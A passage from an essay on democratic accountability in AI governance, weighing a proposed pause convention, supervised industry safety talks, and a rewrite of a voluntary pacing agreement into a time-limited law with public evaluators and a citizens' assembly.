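Its weakest point may be the trigger. A commenter on the note warned that AI could reach the benchmarks without an intelligence explosion, or that everyone could wait for an explosion that never came while smaller dangers accumulated. Companies that didn't want to stop would pressure the experts, and the public would have no obvious way to remove those experts. By Amodei's account, AI was already speeding up its own development in the summer of 2026, and reasonable experts could disagree about whether that should have counted as the trigger.

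One month is also very short. The San Francisco conference took two months to finish the UN charter in 1945, even though the great powers had already agreed on a draft. This convention would have half that time for a series of treaties, and development could resume before any legislature had voted on them. Forethought says the countries could extend the pause. It concedes that the plan wouldn't help if AI took off within days, or if the leading country was only a few months ahead and a month was too much to give up.

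The note doesn't specify how the United States or other countries would choose their delegates. If presidents appointed them, the convention would be an elite bargain with more participants. Voters could elect some of them, or a lottery could select them, but only if governments organised this before the threshold was reached. The note is explicitly unfinished, and its author doesn't plan to develop the idea further.

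### Supervised safety talks

Companies may want to discuss safety long before a treaty or convention exists. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and proposes structured safety talks as a stopgap until Washington has better leadership.

Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* gives lawyers' advice that would suit such talks. Companies should define the subject narrowly and keep making their own decisions about products. A government official could chair the meetings and publish the agenda and minutes. Smaller developers and consumer groups could attend to guard against standards that shut out competitors.

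Supervised talks of this kind would be reasonably visible, but the participants would be unelected, and the talks couldn't produce a joint slowdown without an exemption. Khan, in *Slippery slop*, doubts that companies can supervise themselves at all. She recalls that Meta began governing itself around 2018 and jury trials later revealed it had concealed evidence of harm to children. She wants Congress to consider compulsory testing and truly independent supervision. Talks could be useful in the meantime, as long as nobody treats them as a reason for Congress to stop working on those measures.

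### Rewriting a pacing agreement

Suppose five American developers agree to spend three months on safety tests between major training runs, the kind of arrangement Holland & Knight calls a pacing agreement. Each company hires its own evaluator, whose reports go to its board. The agreement has no end date, and any company can leave at any time.

A more accountable version could work like this:

1. Congress passes a law that permits the agreement and applies the three-month wait to every American developer training above a set amount of compute.
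2. The law expires after two years unless both chambers renew it, and it guarantees them a vote.
3. A public agency assigns the evaluators and pays them from a levy on the industry. A judge settles disputes about what they may publish.
4. Companies publish incident reports within 90 days and pay fines for starting a run early.
5. After a year, an assembly of 150 citizens reviews the limit, and Congress must vote on its main recommendations.

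| Test | Original agreement | Rewritten agreement | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Five boards of directors | Congress, with advice from citizens | Any vote for people in other countries |
| Visibility | Directors see the reports | Anyone can read the reports and the law | Some trade secrets and security details |
| Sanction | Bad publicity | Fines for companies, elections for members of Congress | Any way for voters to remove an executive |
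| Reversal | Only the companies can end it | Congress can repeal it or refuse to renew it | Any way for foreigners to force a review |

The rewritten version is a law with an industry agreement inside it, and it would take much longer to start. If Congress took a year to pass it, a developer could finish several training runs first. Congress could shorten the delay by passing a general law now that allowed an emergency agreement to run for 60 days before a vote. It tried something similar with the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which requires presidents to end most unauthorised military action within 60 days. In 2011 Barack Obama continued bombing Libya beyond that limit, arguing that the operation didn't amount to "hostilities". An AI law would need to define a training run precisely enough to prevent a similar argument.

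People outside the United States would mainly gain access to information. A nurse in Kenya could read the incident reports but couldn't vote out anyone who set the limit, even though a dangerous model might harm her as easily as it harmed an American. Europeans would have a little more power, because the European Commission can order a model off their market. Congress could offer countries that adopted the same rule a seat on the agency that assigns evaluators, or invite foreign members into the assembly, but it is unlikely to give any of them a vote on renewal.
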